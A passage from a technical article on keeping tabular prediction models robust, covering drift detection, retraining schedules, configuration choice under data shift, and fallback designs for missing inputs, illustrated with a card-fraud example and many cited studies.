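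Researchers disagree about whether the gain from informative gaps is real. In Mertens's simulations, values were more likely to be missing for one outcome than for the other. Models with missing-value indicators then had a higher AUC than the true risks, and a lower Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Mertens calls these results inflated because the predictions were further from the patients' true risks. But the simulation defines true risk by the complete features alone, without the pattern of gaps, and Catoire and colleagues would call this a different target. The indicator helps predict who will have the outcome as long as the gaps keep the same relation to it, but can make predictions worse if that relation changes.

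The card issuer may do better to record why each value is missing. Suppose the engineers delete the bank data from a random 5% of training payments to simulate outages. If refusals and simulated outages share one indicator, the model learns their combined fraud rate of about 0.35%. Its scores are then 3.5 times too high in an outage and about a third of what they should be for customers who refuse. With a separate indicator for outages, the model can learn a rate of 0.1% for outages and 1% for refusals. This works only if the serving code can distinguish the two. A timeout produces an error that the code can record, but a failed join often produces no error.

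If the cause of missing data is unknown, specialized training may help. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) presents StableMiss, a method that aims to predict well under patterns of missing data not specified in advance. In a simulation, the researchers trained models on data with completely random gaps and tested them on data whose gaps depended on other features. StableMiss came 39% closer to the best possible predictions than NeuMiss, the next-best method. When the training and test patterns were swapped, the improvement was 24%. These simulated gaps are much simpler than those caused by a real outage.

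Engineers can also test for the problem before release. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends stress tests in which the pattern of gaps differs from the one in training. It also advises removing the indicators and the trees' built-in handling of missing values to see where any gain comes from. For models of networks, *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026) proposes training with half of the values missing for informative reasons, then testing with 0%, 25% and 50% missing at random. The equivalent test for the fraud model is to delete the bank data from every payment in a test set and compare the total predicted fraud with the actual total.

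## The case for keeping the model current by retraining

A tolerant model can handle a missing bank balance, but it still applies the relation between features and fraud that held when engineers trained it. Fraudsters change their methods, and customers' habits shift with the seasons. Advocates of retraining argue that these changes happen however well the pipeline works, so a model has to keep learning from new examples. The gains can be large where tastes change quickly. *Modyn* (Böther, Robroek and colleagues, 2025) cites the food-delivery company GrubHub, whose purchase rate rose by 20% when it retrained its model daily instead of weekly.

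Engineers can retrain on a schedule, such as every Sunday, or when a drift detector, a program that watches for signs of change, raises an alarm. Some systems, especially in advertising, update the model with every new batch of data. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that engineers then have to decide how much the model should learn from each observation instead of when to retrain it.

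### Two drift detectors

The drift detection method, or DDM, dates from 2004. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, start from the idea that a learning model's error rate should fall or stay level while conditions are stable, so a significant rise suggests a change. DDM works as follows:

1. After i labelled cases, it computes the running error rate p and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
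2. It remembers p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
3. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and starts saving cases.
4. It declares drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, and trains a new model on the saved cases. If the error rate falls back first, it treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose the lowest error rate was 10%, after 1,000 cases. Then s_min is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.0095, and the threshold for drift is 0.1285. At 2,000 cases, a running rate of about 12.1% has a standard deviation of 0.0073, and the two add up to the threshold. Because the running rate covers all 2,000 cases, the error rate in the second thousand must have been about 14.2%.

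DDM detects drift more slowly after a long stable period. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% just after the low point, DDM needs about 240 more cases to declare drift when the low point came at 1,000 cases, and about 640 when it came at 10,000.

Gama and colleagues tried DDM on half-hourly data from an Australian electricity market, using a decision tree to predict whether the price would be above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. They compared DDM's training window with two simple choices and with the best window they could find by checking the test answers.

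| Training data | Error on the last day | Error on the last week |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier data | 18.7% | 23.5% |
| The last year | 12.5% | 24.7% |
| Window chosen by DDM | 10.4% | 19.9% |
| Best window in hindsight | 10.4% | 19.0% |

The last day has only 48 half-hours, and DDM made just one fewer error on it than a model trained on a year of data. The weekly result is stronger, with DDM making about 12 fewer errors in 336 predictions than a tree trained on all the data. DDM kept only the most recent 74 to 80 days of data.

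Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced a detector called ADWIN, which adjusts the length of its window to the rate of change. The window might hold a 1 for each recent wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one. ADWIN tries cutting the window at different points and compares the average of the older part with that of the newer part. If any cut gives a difference above a limit, ADWIN drops the oldest values and tries again, until no cut does. In the simplest version, the limit is

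ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of values in the two parts, n is their total and δ is the acceptable rate of false alarms.

With 1,000 values in each part and δ = 0.05, ADWIN's limit is 10.9 percentage points. An error rate of 10% in the older part would have to rise to about 21% in the newer part, whereas DDM raised an alarm at 14.2%. ADWIN is more conservative because its limit is adjusted for all the cuts it tries, while DDM repeats the same test after every case without adjustment. With 10,000 values in each part, ADWIN's limit falls to 3.8 percentage points.

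Both detectors need labels to arrive promptly if they track errors. ADWIN can also track a feature's average, which needs no labels, but a failed join could then trigger it as easily as a real change.

### Do alarms beat a schedule?

Böther and colleagues compared rules for retraining an image classifier on yearbook photographs arranged by date. Their drift rules measured how much new images differed from earlier ones, without labels. The automatic rule triggered retraining whenever this difference was among the top 5% of the previous 15 measurements.

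| Retraining rule | Retraining runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 75 | 93.1% |
| Every three years | 26 | 92.8% |
| Automatic drift threshold | 14 | 92.7% |
| Fixed drift threshold, one-day window | 8 | 90.1% |
| Fixed drift threshold, five-day window | 3 | 88% |

The automatic rule lost only 0.4 points of accuracy with fewer than a fifth of the yearly runs. However, every rule used the same total number of training images, because each run continued training the previous model on the images that had arrived since the last run. The automatic rule therefore mainly saves the fixed work around each run, such as the checks a new model must pass before release.

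When a drop in accuracy triggers retraining, the number of runs can depend heavily on the threshold. In a second test, a model sorted the titles of about two million research papers into subjects. Retraining whenever accuracy fell below 75% required 154 runs, while retraining whenever it fell below 70% required 12.

*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) explains why one manufacturer retrained on a schedule instead of waiting for drift alarms. The engineers argued that a drift alarm comes only after the model has made poor predictions. They also wanted to know in advance when the model would change, and frequent retraining required few resources because each training set had only about 100 examples. The first argument holds for alarms that track errors, but not always for those that track inputs. In the yearbook test, the one-day drift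 rule triggered retraining shortly before the old model's accuracy fell in the 1970s.

Input alarms, by contrast, can miss concept drift. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) compared daily retraining with retraining triggered by an alarm that does not track labels. On a synthetic stream, the alarm triggered 15% as many retraining runs, and the two log losses differed by less than 0.003. Alarm-triggered retraining also did nearly as well as daily retraining on financial and web-traffic data, but it did substantially worse on heart recordings, because the relation between the signals and their labels had changed.

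A drift detector also takes no account of what retraining costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, include this cost in the decision. They define α as the cost of one retraining run divided by the loss if every prediction in one period were wrong. L is the most that training data one period newer can change the error rate. They prove that the best schedule over T periods has at most

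T − √(α/L)

retraining runs. For twelve monthly decisions with α = 0.5 and L = 0.01, the limit is 4.9, so an issuer should retrain at most four times. If newer data change the error rate by at most 0.4 percentage points a month, the limit is below one and the issuer should not retrain at all.

Regol and colleagues' method forecasts the accuracy of present and future models, then retrains if the expected saving justifies the cost. On the electricity data, ADWIN retrained about once per trial regardless of the retraining cost. The best schedule in hindsight averaged 5.6 retrainings when the cost was low and none when it was high, while the forecasting method averaged 2.5 and 0.1. Regol and colleagues criticize detectors for retraining far too often when the cost is high, but on these data ADWIN also retrained too rarely when it was low. The forecasting method had the lowest combined cost on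 six of the seven datasets.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared a monitoring loop that used an alarm to decide when to retrain with a schedule that retrained after every 3,000 cases. It fixed its criteria for success before the main run. The loop did no better than the schedule. On streams without drift, the loop never retrained, while the schedule retrained three times unnecessarily. When the comparison included a penalty for retraining, the loop did better than the schedule on these stable streams and not detectably worse on any others.

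The best retraining policy also depends on the kind of drift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) found that policies that relied heavily on retraining did best after abrupt changes, and that lightweight, frequent refits worked well when earlier conditions kept returning. A simple schedule is therefore a reasonable starting point when retraining takes few resources and the data change often. An alarm is more useful when long stable periods would make most scheduled runs unnecessary.

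### How much of the past to keep

Each retraining run also needs a training window. A short window lets the model adapt quickly but gives it fewer examples, while a long one may include data from conditions that no longer apply. The semiconductor engineers expected a fixed number of recent examples to suit irreversible changes, and a varying number to suit recurring patterns, for which older data can become useful again. Another option is to keep old examples but give them less weight as they age.

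Starting from the old model's weights has a similar effect. Iyer, Acharya and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction*, describe how Microsoft's Bing did this for search advertising. Each day, training started from the previous day's weights and made only a few passes through about two million new examples. Alternatively, the engineers minimized

loss on the new data + (λ/2)‖w − w_old‖²,

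where w are the new weights and w_old the old ones. A large λ keeps the model close to its predecessor. The two methods gave similar results when the learning rate times the number of passes times λ equalled 1, provided the first two were small. Five or ten passes worked best. Two or three taught the model too little, and 50 or more fitted it too closely to a single day.

Over three months, gradual updating improved a measure based on log loss by up to about 1.5% compared with a model that never changed. It also did better on several days than daily retraining from scratch on the previous week's data, and it avoided two sharp drops that the engineers attribute to unusual data. The second comparison does not isolate the benefit of starting from old weights, because the gradually updated model had learned from months of data and the retrained model from only a week. Retraining on a longer window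 might have closed much of the gap.

Slow learning limits the damage from a bad day but delays adaptation to a real change. In the earlier example of the failed join, a model trained on six normal days and one bad one predicted about 41 too many frauds per million payments after the repair. If each daily update instead moves the model's fraud rates a tenth of the way towards the new day's figures, the excess is about 23. A week later, the bad day has left the seven-day window, but the gradually updated model still predicts about 11 too many. A week after a real, lasting change, the gradually updated model has made only 52% of the adjustment, whereas the model trained on a seven-day window has made all of it.

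### Labelling only the doubtful cases

Labeling data is expensive in some fields, so engineers want to label the cases where the model is probably wrong. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (Wang, Lenihan and Wang, 2025) presents Prom, a program that finds such cases. Prom sets aside about 10% of the training data and compares each new case with the most similar of these examples. It takes the comparison examples whose label matches the model's prediction and calculates the share that look at least as unusual as the new case. A low share suggests that the model has not seen such a case before. Prom does this with four measures of unusualness and decides by vote whether to accept the prediction.

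The researchers tested Prom on 13 models that analyze or speed up computer programs. It caught 96% of wrong predictions on average and wrongly flagged 14% of correct ones. They then labelled at most 5% of the flagged cases and retrained the models on those cases. The models that identify security flaws had been trained on code from 2013 to 2020 and were tested on code from 2021 to 2023. Retraining raised their average accuracy from 13.5% to 72.5%.

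That result is better evidence for retraining than for the detector. The old models were right only about 14% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing randomly among the eight types of flaw. Flagging every case would therefore have caught all the errors, and about 86% of the flags would have been correct. Retraining on the same number of randomly chosen cases would show how much the detector's selection contributed. Prom was weakest on the task of predicting whether a program would run faster on a central processor or a graphics chip. It caught every error there, but only 58% of its decisions to accept or reject a prediction were correct.

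### Adapting without a full retraining

A model's scores can become too high or too low while it still ranks cases correctly. Recalibration corrects the scores by fitting a simple adjustment to recent outcomes. If the odds of fraud double for every payment, engineers can double the odds in each score, so 1% becomes about 2%. Estimating one number takes far fewer labels than training a new model, but this correction cannot move a newly risky kind of payment up the ranking. Under two of the three kinds of drift in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, the monitored retraining loop failed a test of being no worse than recalibration alone.

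An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, can be updated one model at a time. Some ensembles for data streams use a drift detector on each model and replace the models whose accuracy has declined. The remaining models keep what they learned from older data.

Tabular foundation models can adapt without changes to their weights. Developers train such a model once on a large number of synthetic tables. The model then predicts each new case from a set of labelled examples, called its context, that is supplied with the case. Engineers keep the model current by replacing old examples in the context with newer ones.

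In *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine streams. Google's TabFM, given the most recent labelled examples as context, averaged 86.9% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for Streaming Random Patches, an ensemble of decision trees that learns continuously. The foundation models also recovered quickly after an abrupt change in one synthetic stream, although the tree ensemble overtook TabFM later in that stream.

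A simple rule for choosing examples was enough in most cases. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) proposed keeping recent and uncertain examples and removing redundant ones in *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning*. They reported improvements of up to 27% over conventional stream learners. Verma and colleagues found that keeping the latest examples worked about as well with the same foundation model, so most of that improvement probably came from the model. More careful selection helped on one stream of electricity-meter readings when labels arrived late.

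The model's context needs frequent updates to keep predictions accurate. On the meter data, TabICL was 90.6% accurate when its context was updated after every example, 87.5% when it was updated every 100 examples, and 71.0% when it was updated every 1,000. Updating less often saved little time, because the model processed the whole context again for every prediction. TabFM took an average of 167 milliseconds per case on graphics chips, compared with 8.5 for Streaming Random Patches on an ordinary processor. TabFM would therefore use most of the 200 milliseconds that the retail bank described earlier allows for scoring a payment.

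Rare outcomes are also a problem, because at that bank's fraud rate of 0.08%, the latest 1,000 payments would contain fewer than one fraud on average. The bank would have to add older frauds to the context and then correct the scores to account for fraud being overrepresented.

### Late labels, cost and unstable predictions

Late labels limit what frequent retraining can achieve. Suppose fraud labels take 60 days to become reliable. With monthly retraining, the newest usable training data are 75 days old on average when the model makes a prediction. Daily retraining reduces this only to about 60 days. If labels arrived immediately, switching from monthly to daily retraining would reduce the average age from 15 days to half a day.

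Advertising models can perform worse if training waits for complete labels. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that at Twitter even a five-minute delay in updates could badly harm performance. Twitter's system therefore recorded every advertisement as unclicked at first, and added a second, positive example if a click arrived. This makes clicks look too rare, because if the true click rate is p, positive examples make up only p/(1 + p) of the training data. A rate of 10%, for example, appears as 9.1%. Engineers can correct for this by reversing the formula or changing how much each example counts in training. In live trials, such corrections raised revenue per thousand requests by 55% compared with uncorrected training.

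A card issuer could use the same method, but its positive examples would still be frauds from weeks ago. The method corrects their share of the training data but adds no information about new kinds of fraud.

Retraining also uses energy and staff time. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) found that how often a model is retrained strongly affects its yearly energy use, and recommends designing applications that need less retraining. Defenders of retraining can point to updates that start from old weights, or to alarms that avoid unnecessary runs, but neither removes the need to check each new model before release.

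Finally, retraining can change a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to changes in the world, as Amazon's engineers found when they retrained weekly. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) studied models that each learn from many time series. Retraining them less often preserved accuracy and made forecasts more stable, and for some series the best choice was not to retrain at all. The study also cites savings of up to 75% in computing costs. A new forecasting model has little to learn when demand follows the same patterns each year, whereas Twitter's model constantly had to handle advertising campaigns that had not existed a few hours earlier.

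## Do configuration choices decide how robust a model is?

Engineers choosing a model may find that several candidates differing in family, settings or random seed score about the same on held-out data. Researchers disagree about whether the choice among them matters for robustness. Some hold that the configuration that does best on ordinary test data usually also does best after the data shifts. Others hold that configurations with equal test results can behave very differently in use, and that engineers cannot tell from the ordinary test which will fail.

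### When the better model stays better

Much of the evidence for relying on ordinary tests comes from images. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks, and tested each on images like those in its training data and on images from another source, place or period. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on a suitable scale, the points usually fell close to a straight line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, ordinary accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. Changing a model's size, regularization or training time moved it along the line but not off it. Models lost accuracy on the new images, but their ranking stayed nearly the same.

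Tissue images from different hospitals were an exception. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate on images from a new hospital.

The pattern is looser in tabular data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three datasets from TableShift, a benchmark with real shifts between regions, income groups and other populations. AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending mainly on the dataset. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data. On a dataset of home-equity loans, however, two versions of the model TabICL had only moderate results before the shift but the best results after it.

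### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can perform differently when an input goes missing. Suppose two providers report the same bank balance, so X1 = X2, and the outcome Y equals that balance. Every model of the form w1X1 + w2X2 with w1 + w2 = 1 then predicts perfectly, so no test on ordinary data can distinguish these models. If the second provider fails and the pipeline records zero, the mean squared error is w2² times the mean squared balance. If the mean squared balance is 1, the error is 0 for a model that uses only the first provider, 0.25 for one that weights them equally, and 1 for one that uses only the second.

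D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 neural networks, with five random seeds for each of three variants of the architecture. On ordinary test data, a normalized version of PR-AUC ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the gaps between the networks widened. These changes reversed some decisions, and for two networks that differed only in their seed, most of the reversals were for different patients or times. A network trained without the time of day did as well on ordinary data, so the others did not need to rely on it.

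Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that a model for shifted data cannot be chosen by its ordinary performance without further assumptions. In the example with two providers, the missing assumption is about which provider will fail.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a correlation can be strong across thousands of models and still barely help predict which of two nearly tied models will do better. Suppose ordinary accuracy varies among models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and accuracy after a shift equals ordinary accuracy minus a constant, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1 point. Ordinary accuracy then explains 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift. But if two models are 0.2 points apart on ordinary data, the better one stays ahead after the shift only 56% of the time. An ordinary test can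 therefore eliminate poor configurations, but it is much less useful for choosing among the last few.

### Trees or neural networks

The choice of model family matters most when features disappear. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained models on complete data from 12 datasets, then removed features at prediction time and filled the gaps with each feature's training average or most common value. The table gives results for six of the 24 models on yes-or-no predictions, with features removed at random. CatBoost and XGBoost are built from decision trees, and the other four are neural networks.

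| Model | Accuracy rank, complete data | Rank, 20% of features missing | Rank, 40% missing | Relative loss of accuracy, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 1 | 22 | 24 | 27.1% |
| CatBoost | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10.5% |
| XGBoost | 3 | 13 | 23 | 21.8% |
| SAINT | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4.2% |
| Simple neural network | 13 | 9 | 7 | 6.2% |
| NODE | 22 | 23 | 20 | 3.1% |

The most accurate model on complete data became the least accurate when 40% of the features were missing. XGBoost lost about twice as much accuracy as CatBoost even though both are tree-based, so comparing trees with neural networks is too coarse. NODE lost the least accuracy of the six models but still ranked low because its accuracy was low to begin with.

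In regression tasks, a small drop in performance was an even less reliable sign of accurate predictions. With 60% of the features missing, CatBoost's error rose by 92% but it still ranked first of 20 models, while TabTransformer's error rose by only 0.2% and it ranked 18th.

Cheng and colleagues report that models that perform better on complete data also tend to perform better when features are missing. That holds for CatBoost but clearly not for ModernNCA. The results for yes-or-no predictions come from only four datasets, and *OmniTabBench* (2026) shows that model rankings vary widely when few datasets are compared. The test also put XGBoost at a disadvantage by filling the gaps with averages, which bypassed its built-in handling of missing values. The rankings therefore describe models that had not been prepared for missing features.

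When all the features arrive but the data change over time, model family seems to matter less. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) compared decision-tree models and neural networks on eight large datasets. Four of these came from TabReD, a benchmark of industrial data whose test cases come from a later period than the training data. Both kinds of model improved in much the same way as the training set grew from 10,000 rows to about ten million.

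*Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Tabular foundation models did worse than conventional ones on data split by time, mostly because those datasets were larger. After adjustment for dataset size, the time split had no significant effect on the rank of the best foundation model. Foundation models had more trouble with groups absent from training, such as a new hospital or country.

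The choice of context examples is also part of a foundation model's configuration. Choosing past cases that resemble the new one can bring in outdated examples. On six TabReD datasets, *TabDivER* (2026) raised the AUC of TabPFN v2 from 0.904 to 0.909 by choosing a more varied context.

### Model size and regularization

Miller and colleagues found that changing a model's size moved it along the line, but Rubachev and colleagues found a different pattern in large tables. They trained 95,700 neural networks of 11 widths, with 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a form of regularization that shrinks a model's weights during training) for each width. On test rows from the same period as the training data, larger networks did better on almost every dataset, and their advantage grew with the amount of data. On the shifted test sets, networks with more than about 100,000 parameters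 usually brought little or no consistent gain over smaller ones.

Regularization can make a model more robust by spreading its reliance across features. In the example with two providers, a small penalty on w1² + w2² favors equal weights, so the error is about 0.25 whichever provider fails. A penalty on |w1| + |w2| doesn't help, because it is the same for every split between two positive weights.

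Regularization can also improve a model's predicted probabilities without much changing how it ranks cases. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) penalized models for departing from prior expectations supplied by a language model. With 242 heart-disease cases for training and 417 from a different distribution for testing, the best version reduced log loss from 0.471 to 0.433 but raised AUC only from 0.878 to 0.886. The study could not distinguish the average AUC improvement from zero, nor the same version's average improvement in log loss on diabetes data.

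### Random seed

The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so engineers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another, but the choice can affect accuracy. In *A Tale of Two Cities*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained a network 30 times to recognize abnormal heart rhythms, changing only the seed, and report accuracy differences of more than 10%.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 language models that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point on ordinary test data, but by much more on most tests with altered sentences. On most of these tests, the two accuracies were only weakly related, so picking the seed with the best ordinary accuracy would not reliably have found a robust model. Averaging several models reduces random variation, but the researchers warn that it may do no better than choosing one model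 carefully.

They also stress that a test result describes one trained model, not the settings that produced it. With recurring training, each new snapshot may rely on the features differently. If Monday's snapshot passes an outage test, that is weak evidence that Tuesday's will pass, especially if training restarts from random weights.

### Encoding of missing values

*Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (Perciballi, Fall and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of ambiguous zeros using six datasets that record the share of each microbe in a person's gut. A zero can mean that the microbe is absent or that the laboratory failed to detect it. The researchers altered only the cases to predict, not the context examples, and always kept the most informative features intact.

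Adding zeros hurt the foundation models more than a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Replacing zeros with plausible positive values did the most damage. After each change, the researchers rescaled the row to keep the total of the shares the same. This also altered the informative features, so some of the damage may come from the rescaling. A payment model that uses shares, such as the fraction of spending in each country, can have the same problem because one missing amount changes all the other shares.

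Even a good encoding cannot recover missing information that the remaining features don't contain. In one of *SHIFT*'s tests, lung-cancer data from the US lacked 175 of the 197 genomic features. The method did better than models that needed imputation, but it scored only 0.57, where 0.5 means ordering patients' survival times at random.

### Validation by time or at random

Engineers use validation data to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. They can hold out random rows or the most recent ones. *Beyond IID* explains the difference with two analysts who have the same payment records. One looks for past frauds that nobody noticed, so a random split matches the task. The other wants to block new frauds as they happen and needs a split by time.

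A random split can make a model look better than it will be in use. In *Aeolus* (2025), a study of flight delays, AUC averaged 0.057 higher across seven models with a random split than with a split by time. *Aeolus* attributes this to future information leaking into training. Part of the gap may also reflect real changes in flight delays over time, which a random split hides.

The split can also lead engineers to choose a worse model. Rubachev and colleagues tuned the same models once on random rows from the training period and once on data closer to the test conditions. The choice made little difference until the training set reached about a million rows. With weather, flight-delay and cooking-time data, neural networks tuned on random rows kept improving on ordinary data as the training set grew, but became worse on later data. LightGBM, a decision-tree model, usually gained less or declined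 only slightly.

These results show that better performance on ordinary data does not always bring better performance after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives one possible explanation, showing that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation. A model that uses irrelevant features to fit wrong labels can still do well on ordinary data, but it makes errors when those features change.

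*Beyond IID* also found that validation by time or group gave better results on average than random validation, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. Of the choices debated, the validation split has the most consistent support, and it usually takes little work to change. Foundation models cannot use a validation split in the same way, because engineers normally add the validation rows to the model's context. Rubachev and colleagues found that adding these rows improved predictions, but the predictions still got worse as the amount of older data grew.

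### Number of features, and a live test at Pinterest

Each extra feature is another input that can fail, but it can also compensate when a different one fails. With equal weights on the two providers, the error is 0.25 if either one fails. If the model drops the second provider, that provider's failures no longer affect it, but the error rises to 1 when the first one fails.

Uninformative features are less of a problem for some models. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) and *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) both found that TabPFN stayed accurate when researchers added irrelevant features. Losing informative features matters more. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the loss in performance had a correlation of 0.74 with the summed strength of the missing features' correlations with the outcome.

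Arun and colleagues describe how Pinterest looks for features that a model can do without. Every day, their program, FORTE, tests the model in current use by shuffling one feature's values among the examples, or replacing them with nulls, and measuring the change in a score such as AUC. FORTE loads the model and data once per run, so testing 300 changes on three million examples took about 1/54 of the time that separate runs would have needed. Replacing a feature with nulls also simulates its outage, so engineers could use the daily results to see which outages would do the most harm.

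A model may work without either of two similar features but not without both, so FORTE also tests features in groups. On a model that ranks images, 189 feature groups passed the individual test. Shuffling them one at a time raised one AUC measure by a total of 6.6%, which suggested that the model would do better without them, but shuffling them all together raised it by only 3.1%. Shuffling them together also reduced PR-AUC for clickthroughs by 3.8%, although the full set looked removable on the other three measures.

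Pinterest then tried removing features from a search model that uses 111 of them to predict how relevant an image is to a query. FORTE selected three sets of features for possible removal, with 32, 48 and 59 features, each larger set containing the smaller ones. When the engineers retrained the model without each set, accuracy on human-labelled examples changed by at most 0.0011 and a separate measure of error improved slightly in every case, so removing any of the three sets looked safe in offline tests.

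In the live trial, none of the three versions significantly reduced the relevance of search results. But removing 59 features worsened a secondary measure that the company uses as a safety limit, so the engineers rejected that version and removed 48 features instead, or 43% of the total.

The offline tests correctly predicted that relevance would hold up, but they missed a decline in a secondary measure they did not include. Arun and colleagues do not name that measure or give the size of the decline, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was. The decline may also be due to chance if the trial checked many such measures. A tie in offline tests shows only that the models are about equal on the chosen measures and data.

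### A stress test before release

These results suggest testing the leading configurations under the failures they are likely to meet. A card issuer could do this in six steps:

1. **Make a shortlist.** Keep the configurations whose ordinary log loss is close to the best, and train each with several seeds.
2. **Test on later data.** *Drift Happens* (2026) divides the data into periods and holds back 30% of each training period. Comparing the results on those held-back cases with results on later periods shows how quickly the model loses accuracy.
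3. **Simulate outages.** Remove each feature group from every test payment, using the same null, default or old value that the live system would supply.
4. **Combine failures.** Remove groups that share a network or database together. Zhang and colleagues found that the damage from combined faults was not the sum of the separate losses.
5. **Look beyond the average.** Compare results for different kinds of customers, and count how many individual decisions change when an input fails.
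6. **Run a canary.** Try the chosen model on a small share of live traffic to look for problems that the offline measures miss.

If two configurations are equally accurate on ordinary data, the issuer can choose the more robust one. Otherwise it has to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness. *Preservation of Feature Stability in Machine Learning under Data Uncertainty* (Capała, Tworek and Sousa, 2024) describes a case of this trade-off. Its method leaves missing features out of the calculation and stays accurate when many values are missing, but an earlier version was noticeably worse than common methods on complete or nearly complete data.

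In an invented example, configuration A has a log loss of 0.200 normally and 0.320 in an outage. Configuration B has 0.205 normally and 0.240 in an outage. If outages affect a share p of requests, B has the lower average loss when

0.080p > 0.005(1 − p), or p > 0.005/0.085 = 5.9%.

| Share of requests affected by an outage | Average log loss, A | Average log loss, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2000 | 0.2050 |
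| 1% | 0.2012 | 0.2054 |
| 5.9% | 0.2071 | 0.2071 |
| 10% | 0.2120 | 0.2085 |

If traffic is even, 5.9% of requests equals almost an hour and a half of outage a day, so A has the lower average loss for most issuers. But an issuer may care more about losses during an outage. If outages affect 1% of requests, B is better only if the issuer weights those losses more than about six times as heavily as other losses.

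The threshold also depends on A's small advantage in ordinary performance, which can change with the seed. If that advantage is 0.003 instead of 0.005, the threshold falls to 3.6%, and if it is 0.007, the threshold rises to 8.0%. The issuer should therefore average each configuration's results over several seeds before comparing them.

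## When inputs fail, does a fallback or a tolerant model lose less?

Even with a robust main model, engineers must decide whether that model or a fallback should score a payment with missing bank data. Supporters of fallbacks argue that the loss is predictable because a fallback never reads the failed inputs. Those who prefer a tolerant model reply that inputs also fail in unplanned combinations, and that one model can score payments in all these cases without a switch.

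Both arguments are overstated. Engineers can measure a tolerant model's loss in advance too. A tolerant model will return a score for an unplanned combination of failed inputs, but nobody has checked how good that score is, and tests of single groups are a poor guide. In the shuffling test by Arun and colleagues at Pinterest, the changes in clickthrough AUC from shuffling each group separately added up to a fall of 10.7%, but shuffling all the groups together raised AUC by 2.0%.

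### Same target, different training data

With unlimited data, a fallback and a tolerant model could make the same predictions. Each pattern of missing inputs has its own best prediction, and engineers can either fit a separate model for each pattern or fit one model flexible enough to learn them all.

When data is limited, it matters which past cases a model learns from. A *reduced model* learns from all past cases after engineers delete the columns that will be missing. Trustly's fallbacks appear to be reduced models. A *pattern-specific model* learns only from past cases in which the same values were actually missing.

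A reduced model and a pattern-specific model can give very different scores. In the earlier example of customers who refuse the bank lookup, the reduced model's scores suit an outage, while the pattern-specific model's scores suit refusals. The issuer therefore needs to know why the data are missing, whichever design it chooses.

Pattern-specific models can also run short of data. Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026), in *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers*, predicted hospital stays for 707 patients from ten health measurements. The patients had 16 patterns of missing values, with between 1 and 243 patients per pattern. Separate models for each pattern did better than simpler methods on the patients used for training, but the advantage disappeared in cross-validation, which tests each model on patients left out of its training.

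A reduced model avoids this shortage because it can learn from every patient who has the remaining values. However, it ignores any information in the fact that a value is missing.

### Sharing strength between patterns

Stempfle, Panahi and Johansson (2022), in *Sharing Pattern Submodels for Prediction with Missing Values*, developed a compromise for linear models. Each pattern m has the weights

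θ + Δ_m,

where θ is common to all patterns and Δ_m is an adjustment for one of them. Training penalizes the size of the adjustments, so a pattern departs from the common weights only if the data support it. In the earlier two-variable example, the common weight on X1 is 1 and the adjustment when X2 is missing is 0.8.

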